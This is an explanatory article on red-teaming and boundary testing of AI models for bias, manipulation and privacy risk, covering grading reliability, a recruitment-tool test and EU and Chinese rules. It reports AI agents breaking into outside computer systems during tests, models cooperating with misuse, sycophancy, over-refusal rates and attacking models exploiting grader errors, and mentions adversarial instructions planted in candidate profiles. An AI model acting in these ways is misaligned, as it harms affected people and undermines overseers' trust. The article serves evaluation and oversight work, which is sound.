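# Red-teaming and boundary testing as evidence of reduced bias, manipulation and privacy risk in AI models

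## What are red-teaming and boundary testing?

Red-teaming and boundary testing are two ways of looking for bad behaviour in an artificial intelligence (AI) model. In red-teaming, people or other models make a structured search for ways to make the model behave badly, acting as adversaries or as ordinary users in difficult situations. In boundary testing, testers use inputs close to the line between what a model should and should not do, to find where its behaviour changes and whether it changes in the right place. Companies often offer such tests as evidence of safety. They typically claim that they have red-teamed their model and tested it at its boundaries, and that it is now less biased and less likely to manipulate people.

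Published documents do not always connect red-teaming and boundary testing to reduced bias, manipulation or privacy risk. The AI company xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is a system card, a report published with a model to describe its tests and their results. It states that xAI reduces the model's tendencies to be "manipulative, or biased". It reports an average political bias of 0.79 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias), but gives no earlier model's score for comparison and does not mention red-teaming. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does report "red-teaming of the refusal boundary" by outside evaluators, but they worked on an early version of the model and focused on catastrophic risk, so their work is only loosely relevant to bias or everyday manipulation.

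### Origins of red-teaming

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US military used the term formally as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues). In the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams work on the security of classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts to do similar work.

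Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had a background in the military or computer security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever, and the White House included the practice in its 2023 executive order on AI. In July 2024, the UK communications regulator Ofcom wrote in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* that every major model developer claimed to do some form of red-teaming.

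In its generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines red-teaming as a structured exercise that probes an AI system for flaws and vulnerabilities "such as inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". The exercise often takes place in a controlled environment with the developer's cooperation.

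The word "discriminatory" extends red-teaming well beyond its original military meaning. A military red team plays an enemy with its own plans, but a chatbot can give worse career advice to people with foreign names without anyone attacking it. NIST therefore allows members of the public to serve as red-teamers alongside experts, and AI models to lead part of the work.

Even within NIST, the definition varies. Its online glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* keeps the search for flaws but drops the examples of bad output, while its report on the ARIA pilot (NIST, 2025) restricts the term to stress testing by human testers. Feffer and colleagues compared six real exercises and found that they differed in purpose, who took part and what the organisers disclosed afterwards. They concluded that red-teaming may be valuable, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk verges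 on "security theater". Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it has red-teamed its model unless the company also says who searched, for what, and for how long.

### Boundary testing, in software and in language models

Boundary testing has an exact meaning in ordinary software engineering. The University of Ottawa's textbook glossary entry *boundary testing* (2001) defines it as testing at the edges of equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that a program should treat alike. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) gives the example of a login name that must have 6 to 15 characters. The tester tries names of 5, 6, 15 and 16 characters, plus an empty one, because programmers tend to make mistakes at the edges, such as writing "less than 5" instead of "less than 6".

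Even in this simple setting, the method misses some faults. A program that rejects only names of exactly 5 characters will pass the tests at 5 and 6 but wrongly accept a name of 4 characters. Hamburg and Roman list ten wrong versions of the lower limit, and tests at 5 and 6 catch eight of them.

The technique also relies on order. If names of 7 and 12 characters are valid, so is every length in between, and a few tests at the edges can stand for the whole range. Requests in ordinary language have no such order, and a harmful wording can lie between two harmless ones. Testers of language models still probe the edge, but their results there don't guarantee how the model will handle other requests.

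Boundary testers usually write two near-identical requests that fall on either side of a policy line. Suppose the policy allows a model to explain manipulation but not to carry it out. One request could be "Explain how campaigns have used fear to keep older people from voting by post", and the other "Write a text message that will scare older people out of voting by post". The model should give the explanation and decline to write the message. Writing the message would be wrongful compliance, and withholding the explanation would be wrongful refusal, also called over-refusal.

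*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a generator that builds training data on this pattern. It takes one topic and produces a request for facts, history or explanation, then a request for something like propaganda or targeted manipulation. Of the requests that the model should refuse, the generator aims for 40% clear cases, 40% borderline and 20% mixed. In a test, the choice of proportions would affect the results, because the same model will usually score better on a set with more clear cases.

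A tester has to count both wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance, because a model can do well on one by doing badly on the other. A model that refuses everything, for example, never complies wrongfully. XSTest, a test set that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts built on the same templates. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports XSTest results for a model with extra training in how to refuse. The model wrongly refused only 3.6% to 9.2% of the safe prompts, but it also refused only 17.0% of the unsafe ones, down from 59.0% before the extra training. Developers' own reports can show a similar split. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

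A pair also shows the model's behaviour at only two points. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) makes this objection to over-refusal benchmarks in general, arguing that because they treat each prompt on its own, they measure how often a model refuses harmless requests but not whether its boundary holds when the wording changes slightly. It proposes testing a cluster of paraphrases with the same intent and checking whether the model flips from acceptance to refusal.

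"Boundary testing" has no settled definition in AI. In xAI's phrase, the boundary is between answering and refusing. OpenAI writes in its GPT-6 Astra system card that the model is better at "respecting safety and security boundaries", but those boundaries are the limits of the access that people have given an AI agent. Customers therefore need to know which boundary a company means when it says a model has passed boundary tests.

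Tests for bias also use pairs of inputs, but the two answers should match, whereas they should differ when the inputs fall on opposite sides of a policy line. In a paired test, the inputs are alike except for one detail, such as a name or a political side, and the tester compares the outputs. xAI uses this method to measure sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Its testers take a question about UFO sightings and add in one version that the user believes in aliens and in the other that the user does not. The model fails if its two answers differ substantially. Grok 4.20 failed on 35% of such pairs and the older Grok 4 on 36%.

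### Searches, measurements and verdicts

A red team searches for failures in a model and can follow whatever looks promising. This freedom helps it find failures but makes its results hard to compare across models because, as Ofcom points out, red-teamers use different attacks on different models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs, so people can compare failure rates across models. These rates depend on the grader, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, and graders are often unsure. In the uncalibrated results of the ARIA pilot, annotators judging whether a chatbot had broken a rule answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

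In the same pilot, an application's risk score depended heavily on the type of test. NIST tested the same applications with fixed prompts, red-teaming and field testing (people using the chatbot in realistic conditions), and scored the risk under each on a scale up to 10. A travel planner scored 0.72 on fixed prompts and 2.88 under red-teaming, as one would expect if adversaries find more problems than a fixed list reveals. But a meal planner scored 6.30 on a list of just eight prompts and only 3.39 under red-teaming. Red-teaming therefore doesn't always produce a higher risk score than fixed prompts, and neither test can replace the other.

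An audit judges a system against a standard and ends in a verdict. Wood and Duggan, security researchers whom Feffer and colleagues cite, insisted in 2000 that red-teaming "is not an audit", because treating it as one could make people share less about possible weaknesses. But companies use the word "audit" loosely. For example, xAI's "alignment audit" is an automated tool that puts the model into scenarios written to provoke bad behavior, which is much closer to red-teaming.

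### The model and the product

A developer builds a model, and a deployer uses it in a product or service. One company can be both. The product adds components to the model, such as filters and a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message).

Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, a case study in the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, shows why both a model and the product built on it need testing. More than 20 specialists first probed OpenAI's GPT-4 without any of Microsoft's safeguards. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat, which Microsoft built on GPT-4, with the safeguards on. They started with a list of known risks from the first round and still found new ones.

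A product can be safer or more dangerous than the model it is built on. Anthropic found that the system prompt on its own website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. xAI found that Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of agentic test scenarios, and in 32% when the system prompt encouraged misuse. The comparable figure for Grok 4 with such a prompt was 16%, and xAI attributes the increase to Grok 4.20 being better at following instructions. Deployers write their own system prompts, so they cannot assume that the developer's test results apply to their products.

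Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that testing against clear product safety specifications should come before testing for "abstract social biases". This is a fair criticism of vague tests but a weaker reason to leave bias out, because a specification can include it. For example, a specification could require a hiring tool to give the same rank to CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

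### The three risks

Bias covers two problems that need different tests. One is unequal treatment, where a model serves some people worse than others. NIST gives the example of a language model that performs worse in certain dialects or in languages other than English. The other is slanted content, such as image generators that show too few women when asked for a picture of a CEO, or political answers that favour one side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets the goal of treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Any such test needs a baseline, and people disagree about the right one. NIST avoids the dispute by choosing examples in which the AI system leaves someone worse off than they would be with no AI.

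Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, whereas persuasion by reasons gives people something they can weigh and reject. A shopping assistant is persuading if it compares two insurance policies and recommends the more expensive one, but manipulating if it invents a deadline so that the customer won't stop to compare. This distinction is hard to test, and developers measure quite different things under the same name. xAI's 2025 model card reports sycophancy results under "Manipulation", while the entry under that heading in its 2026 card is a word game in which one AI model tries to trick another into saying a codeword.

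Privacy loss is the exposure or inference of personal data. Exposure can come from memorisation, in which a model retains passages of its training data and can later reproduce them. NIST warns that a model may also infer sensitive facts that were neither in its training data nor disclosed by the user, by combining information from separate sources. A wrong inference can also harm the person it concerns, for instance if somebody acts on it.

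### Three different claims

A company that cites its tests for any of these risks may be claiming that it found faults, that the model shows fewer faults than before, or that few faults remain. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

Suppose a red team finds 40 requests that draw biased answers from a model. The developer retrains the model, the team sends the same 40 requests again, and every answer is now fair. The exercise has found faults and shown an improvement on those 40 requests, but the developer may have fixed the answers to those wordings without removing the underlying bias. To show that the new model is less biased in general, the developer would have to test both versions on fresh requests with the same grader. Neither comparison shows how many faults remain. Estimating that requires a sample of requests resembling real use and a grader that can recognise the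 fault, and even then a run without failures only sets an upper limit on the likely failure rate.

Red-teaming on its own supports only the claim that testers found faults. Microsoft treated it that way with Bing Chat. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the weekly sessions supplied examples from which other teams built larger test sets, and did not replace measurement at scale. Developers tend to claim more in announcements. OpenAI re-ran old attacks on GPT-6 Astra and carried out new rounds of automated red-teaming. Based on a separate set of evaluations, it also declared the model "better aligned" than its predecessor, meaning that it behaves more as its developer intends. In *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that scores on simulated everyday tasks cannot support that conclusion, and that OpenAI should say "better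 on the evals" if that is what it means.

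## How is a test run, from plan to repair?

A red-teaming exercise begins with choosing which harm to look for and should end with a repair and further testing. Ofcom describes four steps: the organisers assemble a team and set its objectives, the team writes prompts and enters them into the model, someone analyses the outputs, and the company acts on the findings and perhaps publishes them.

In October 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation for software security, released a more detailed procedure, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026). It has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, explained the phases when a draft came out in July. After planning, testers gather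 information about the system and map every point where someone could reach or influence it. They attack it, check whether a successful attack outlasts a single chat session, and measure the damage, such as what data leaked. Then they score and report the findings, and the company responsible for the system makes repairs and turns the successful attacks into repeat tests.

Most of these phases follow the steps of an intruder. They suit privacy testing, since a leak often involves an attacker who takes some route to the data, but they suit bias testing less well. If a careers tool gives women less encouraging advice than men, there is no attack to escalate. Ofcom's looser steps fit such a case better, and most of the work is choosing inputs and grading outputs.

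### Planning the exercise

The plan has to define the harm precisely enough for testers to agree on when they have found it. Ofcom recommends giving examples of content that meets the definition, and setting a failure rate above which the company will treat the model as unsafe. It makes sense to set that rate before testing, since a company that has already seen its results can pick a rate that its model stays below.

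Next, the team decides which kinds of users to imitate. Ofcom distinguishes ordinary use, deliberate misuse and attempts to get past safety filters. In its fictional example, a social media service tests a chatbot for content that promotes eating disorders. The team imagines one child who comes across such content while asking about exercise or celebrities, and another who already has an eating disorder and uses code words to search for the content. The two children would type different things, so a test that imitated only one would miss part of the risk.

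The team also has to choose which version of the model to test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-offs. Testing an early model without safeguards can show what the developer will have to guard against, but the failures found may be out of date by release. A released product has all its protections in place, including monitoring and enforcement against abusive accounts, but users are already exposed to whatever the test finds.

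Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* advises companies to test with and without safeguards, to see how much difference the safeguards make. It also recommends testing through the interface that customers will use, and stating in the report which version was tested. Otherwise, customers can't tell whether the results apply to the product on sale.

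Microsoft suggests recruiting some testers with security experience and some ordinary users who had no part in building the product. Local knowledge matters too. Ofcom describes an exercise in which testers from the safety company ActiveFence wrote Bengali prompts using a particular nationalist movement's phrases, which a list of prompts translated from English would probably have missed.

Testers then need access, time and instructions. According to Ofcom, OpenAI invited 50 specialists to test GPT-4, and each spent 10 to 40 hours on it. Ahmad and colleagues give testers open-ended instructions for discovering new risks, and fixed topics and reporting formats for examining known ones. The interface also affects what testers find. Access through code lets them send many prompts quickly, while the ordinary product shows them what users will see.

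For each finding, the tester records at least the prompt, the output, the date and an identifier that lets someone reproduce it. Testers need these records to repeat the test after a repair. OpenAI's testers usually also record the type of harm and its severity, and sometimes explain the severity rating.

### People and automated testers

People are good at finding problems that nobody had listed. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past its defences by describing things that look similar. Other testers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when replying. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI then built automated tests to detect when the model strayed from its assigned voice.

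Human testing is slow, however. Ofcom notes that Anthropic took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 paid workers. Human testers also struggle to notice small differences between groups. Someone who reads one answer to a female applicant can't see that male applicants get slightly warmer answers on average. Detecting that difference takes hundreds of pairs of answers, which a program can produce in an afternoon.

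Automated testers often repeat known attacks or produce new ones that don't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). OpenAI tried to correct this by training an attacking model with one reward for success and another for differing from its earlier attempts. This produced more varied attacks, but a grader still has to decide what counts as success, and an attacking model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

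Automated findings need checking before a company's count of "issues found" means much. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) gives a small example from automated searches for security failures in AI agents. One 180-second search reported 26 findings, but only 5 were real attacks, all of the same type. Three 60-second searches by a simpler program reported 7 findings, of which 3 were real attacks, of two types.

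Developers usually combine the two methods. For DALL-E 3, human testers explored freely and found gaps in areas such as misleading images. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. A GPT-4 grader checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. The company could then run the same prompts on later versions.

By that stage the test is close to a benchmark, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automation blurs the line between the two. In January 2025 Microsoft published lessons from red-teaming 100 generative AI products. According to the summary in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), those lessons were that automation widens coverage, human oversight remains indispensable, and red-teaming differs fundamentally from benchmarking. The distinction matters in practice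 because, as Microsoft's planning guide notes, readers may mistake a handful of striking examples for a measure of how common a harm is.

### Grading the outputs

Grading starts with written criteria, and small choices in them can change the result. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people scored outputs from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request) and counted scores of 3 or higher as harmful. They judged whether the model went along with the request, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it would never run. Graders who counted only working code as harmful would have reported fewer failures from the same outputs.

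ActiveFence has used a scale that separates refusals from answers in which the model failed to understand the request. A simple "safe" or "unsafe" label would mark both as safe, but according to Ofcom, the company argues that a more capable model might understand the same request and comply.

Graders applying the same criteria can still disagree. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which they give the same verdict, but this is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two graders read the same 100 outputs and each flags two as failures, with no output flagged by both. They agree on 96 outputs, but on none of the failures.

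Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, *p*ₒ is 0.96. Each grader passes 98% of outputs and flags 2%, so *p*ₑ is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.9608. Kappa is therefore about −0.02, which means the graders agreed no more often than if they had each flagged 2% of outputs at random.

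This happens in practice when models do the grading. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to grade the same answers in English and in five translations. One group of answers concerned violence and similar overt harms, and the other concerned advice in regulated fields and automated decisions about people. When judging whether answers in the second group were refusals, Command-A gave matching verdicts across languages 99.89% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.00. Almost none of those answers were refusals, so the matching verdicts gave very little evidence that Command-A could identify refusals consistently across languages.

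The graders were generally more consistent on overt harm than on advice and automated decisions. There, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers unsafe on the grounds that a model should not give such advice at all, while the other graders were more lenient. Reading the answers more carefully wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about the rule itself. A company could therefore improve its reported safety just by choosing a different grader. Tests for bias in hiring or lending fall into this category, which is harder to grade consistently.

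Two papers measured how well model graders agree with people. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested model safety in South Asian languages. Its 18 bilingual annotators checked a sample of 3,000 outputs, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs with a kappa of 0.64. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two model graders with three people on 80 examples. The models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another, and gave exactly the same score for 86.7% of final answers.

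*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a much worse result for outputs produced under attack. Of 6,642 outputs that one model grader had flagged as harmful, people judged only 1,437 (about 22%) to be harmful. Four other model graders, tested on a balanced selection of these outputs, did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

The way the study selected outputs explains part of the gap. It kept only outputs that the first grader had flagged, rightly or wrongly. Some of the attacks also tried up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives a grader many chances to raise a false alarm. The graders would probably do better on a random sample of ordinary answers, and more recent models might also do better. But red teams produce outputs like these, so a grader that passed its checks on ordinary conversations may still be unreliable in red-teaming.

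The study also couldn't measure how many harmful outputs the first grader missed, because people did not label the outputs it passed. These errors matter most when a company wants to report a clean result, so people should recheck a sample of outputs that the grader passed, as well as those it flagged.

Human graders also have limits. One of Ofcom's interviewees said that reviewers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that eight practitioners used some form of human evaluation but chose their annotators in different ways, with no common standard.

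### A job-matching tool in Singapore

A 2026 test of a recruitment tool shows how these steps fit together. It was part of Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme in which specialist firms test AI applications that companies are deploying. The sandbox has supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

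The case study *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes how the testing firm AIDX examined a feature of JobStreet, a job site owned by SEEK. When a jobseeker opens an advertisement, the feature compares it with their profile, explains how well they fit the job and suggests how to stand out. SEEK and AIDX chose four risks to test for: invented or missing facts, undesirable content (including leaks of personal data), vulnerability to adversarial prompts, and bias. They did not test for manipulation, although the tool advises people on whether a job is worth applying for.

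AIDX had a language model write profiles of about 30 fictional candidates in each of three industries: office administration, information technology, and hospitality and tourism. AIDX used no real jobseekers' data. Staff checked that the profiles were realistic. SEEK paired them with real job advertisements from April 2026, ran them through a copy of the live system, and sent the outputs to AIDX for grading.

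The tool takes a profile and an advertisement as input, so AIDX placed harmful requests and adversarial instructions in the profile's summary. A model then graded how far the tool had followed them, from 1 to 5, and people checked the scores and the model's reasoning. AIDX tried each prompt with only one candidate profile, so a prompt that failed might have worked with a different one.

AIDX tested for invented facts using the profiles of 100 candidates and 900 reworded versions of them. It split each of the tool's answers into claims and counted how many the profile and advertisement supported. An answer with five claims, four of them supported, scored four out of five. AIDX also used a model to judge whether the tool gave similar answers when only the wording of a profile had changed.

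To test for bias, AIDX started with 10 to 15 candidates per industry and produced about 5,000 profiles in all. It varied race, gender and sexuality, language, the prestige of past employers, and education. A model then compared the answers for the altered profiles with those for the originals. AIDX did not test age, nationality, marital status or disability. The case study lists religion as tested in one passage and as not tested in another.

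AIDX spent 40 working days on the JobStreet exercise, including 15 preparing the test datasets, and SEEK spent another four. Ofcom estimated that its fictional chatbot test would take 143 person-days, so the JobStreet exercise took relatively little work.

The published case study gives no scores or pass rates, so readers can't tell whether the tool treated applicants equally or how often it invented facts. The case study is evidence that SEEK commissioned a structured test, but a customer couldn't use it to show that the tool has little bias.

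It does describe a trade-off between safety and usefulness. When controls are too strict, the system avoids harmful outputs but gives neutral or passive answers. A jobseeker who reads only that "some of your skills may be relevant" learns almost nothing. Such answers can also improve a tool's score on a bias test, because a tool that gives everyone the same bland answer treats every pair of applicants equally. Testers therefore need to score usefulness as well as fairness.

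According to the case study, testers can also mistake a crash or timeout for a deliberate safeguard. If they count every missing answer as a safe one, an unreliable product will look safer than it is. They should record technical errors separately from refusals.

### Building a boundary test from paired applicants

A boundary test of such a tool would examine the line between facts that should change its advice and facts that should not. If an advertisement for a payroll clerk asks for three years' experience, the tester writes a profile of someone with exactly three. An applicant with ten years would probably get an encouraging answer under any name, so a profile that just meets the requirement is more likely to reveal a bias.

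The tester then makes three altered copies:

| Change to the profile | What should happen to the advice |
|---|---|
| Same facts in different words | It should stay the same |
| A name that suggests another race or gender | It should stay the same |
| Two years' experience instead of three | It should mention the shortfall |

A grader reads each answer with the name removed and decides whether it encourages the person to apply, encourages them with reservations, or discourages them. The tester repeats this for many applicant profiles and runs each one several times, because language models can give different answers to the same input.

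The reworded copies show how often the tool's advice changes when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose the tester uses 200 applicants, and the advice changes for 12 of them after rewording and for 30 after a change of name. The extra 18 suggest that the name affects the advice. If the name had changed the advice for only 13, there would be little sign of bias.

The copies with less experience are included to check that the test can detect a difference at all. If the advice rarely changes even when an applicant has too little experience, the tool's answers may be too generic, or the grader may be missing differences between them. Equal treatment across names would then be weak evidence that the tool is unbiased.

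Some details are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant. Fluent English is relevant to a job answering customers' calls but may be irrelevant to one in a warehouse. AIDX's language category was partly about wording that signals an elite upbringing and has no bearing on the work. A tester has to decide whether such a detail is relevant to each advertisement, and should do so before seeing the results.

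### Repairing the fault and testing again

Red-teaming doesn't make a model safer until someone acts on the findings. Experts told Ofcom that companies can find repairs difficult and sometimes skip them in their eagerness to release a product. One expert said that companies are less likely to fix a failure that appears only after a long conversation (more than 20 exchanges, for example), because ordinary users rarely have conversations that long.

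Suppose the test of the payroll advertisement shows that certain names lead to less encouraging advice. The company could retrain the model on examples in which applicants with those names get equal treatment. The model might learn to treat applicants equally whatever their names, or it might improve only for names like the ones in the examples.

It could instead add a filter that removes names before the model sees the profile. That takes away one clue, but a school, a club or a first language can suggest the same thing about the applicant. Many filters for harmful content have a similar gap, since one that blocks a phrase may let through a misspelling of it.

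An easier repair is to change the system prompt, for instance by telling the model to ignore race and gender. This works only as far as the model follows the instruction. The company could also limit the product to listing matching skills, with no opinion on whether to apply. That removes the judgement in which the bias appeared, but it also makes the tool much less useful.

A company can fix every input that failed and still leave the cause in place. Ofcom cites a 2023 exercise in which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how readily OpenAI's and Google's chatbots would produce false narratives. Both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards, but five months later the chatbots produced such narratives to the same degree.

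The next step is to run the tests again. In the final phase of the OWASP manual, as NeuralTrust describes it, successful attacks become regression tests, which run automatically whenever developers change the system. These tests are good at catching known faults that return, but testers also need new inputs to show that a repair has fixed the underlying cause.

Testers can get fresh inputs by withholding some of the original failures from the people making the repair and by writing new requests afterwards. They should also run harmless requests, in case the repair has made the model refuse too much. Srivastava and colleagues add that attack success rates can differ between sessions, so testers should run each set several times and average the results before crediting the repair with an improvement.

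## What do laws and regulators ask of such tests?

Laws seldom require the whole cycle of testing, repair and retesting. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to run adversarial tests, and a Chinese standard sets scores that a model should reach. In some American states, a company accused of breaking the law can use its tests to defend itself. The White House has so far relied on promises from companies.

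### A duty to test: the EU AI Act

The strictest testing rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm on a large scale. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The article sets no minimum number of attempts and no required score.

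The Act also does not specify which risks to test for. Its definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights, and its preamble mentions discrimination and loss of privacy. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

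The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. That fits a political influence campaign better than a shopping assistant that invents a deadline. Discrimination and privacy appear in the code only as examples of further risks to consider. A developer could therefore follow the code closely and do much less testing for bias than for manipulation. (European data-protection authorities have their own guidance on models that may retain personal data.)

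A developer has to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. For models with systemic risk, the documentation includes evaluation results and, where applicable, a detailed description of how the developer organised its red-teaming. Signatories of the code also send the AI Office a report on each new model, normally before release. It explains how they tested the model, what they found and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

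The report must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples are too few to estimate a grader's error rate, but they let an official see what kind of output the grader passed. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that follows neither the code nor a recognised European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what developers submit, so the AI Office may know much about a model's tests that customers never see.

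The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. On that date it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access for that purpose, order corrective measures, and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

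Reported enforcement has so far consisted mostly of questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, Mills (2026) reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

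During tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about these incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

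A Commission spokesman had already warned in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so it will have to rely heavily on developers' own tests. Because the public part of enforcement has centred on security, nobody outside the AI Office yet knows how much red-teaming for manipulation the office would accept as enough.

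The Act also requires developers of AI for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to examine their training and test data for bias. Lawmakers have postponed most of its rules for high-risk uses until 2 December 2027.

### A pass mark: China's security standard

China has gone much further in quantifying safety. A national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but one of its stated purposes is to support the official registration of such services.

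The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. The first group is political and includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Nine kinds concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or region of origin. Two others are infringements of privacy and of personal information rights. None of the 31 kinds is specifically about manipulating the user. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks.

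An appendix sets out how to test this. The company builds three banks of questions, updates them at least once a month, and draws random samples from them:

| What the test checks | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model refuses what it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
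| The model answers what it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

For the first test, people check one sample and automated tools check another, and both must reach 90%. This is the only threshold that appears in both the body of the standard and its appendix. The two limits on refusals appear only in the appendix, which is labelled "for reference", so they have less force.

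The two limits on refusals amount to a boundary test. With a sample of 300 questions from each bank, a model can answer at most 15 that it should refuse and refuse at most 15 that it should answer, so it can't pass by refusing everything. The two banks also cover many of the same subjects, including ethnicity, gender, religion and China's political system.

However, the method doesn't require a company to choose borderline questions. The body of the standard requires refusal only where a question is "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, so a question bank made up of clear cases could satisfy it. The model would then pass without anyone learning how it handles borderline requests.

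The 90% threshold has a different weakness because it applies to an average over very different risks. The main bank needs only 50 questions on gender discrimination. If it holds 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of those 50. A model could give a discriminatory answer to all 25 and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. Privacy counts for even less, since the bank needs only 20 questions on it, or about 10 in the sample. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would require many more questions on the risks that have few.

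Companies can influence the score in other ways. They write their own questions and their own procedures for recognising each risk. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but does not require fresh questions for the second test.

Still, the standard avoids some common faults in company testing. It fixes the pass mark in advance and calls for a new safety assessment after each important update. It defines model output as what the model produces before any further processing, so a product's filters can't hide the model's failures. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition between Chinese developers.

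### A defence: Texas, Colorado and California

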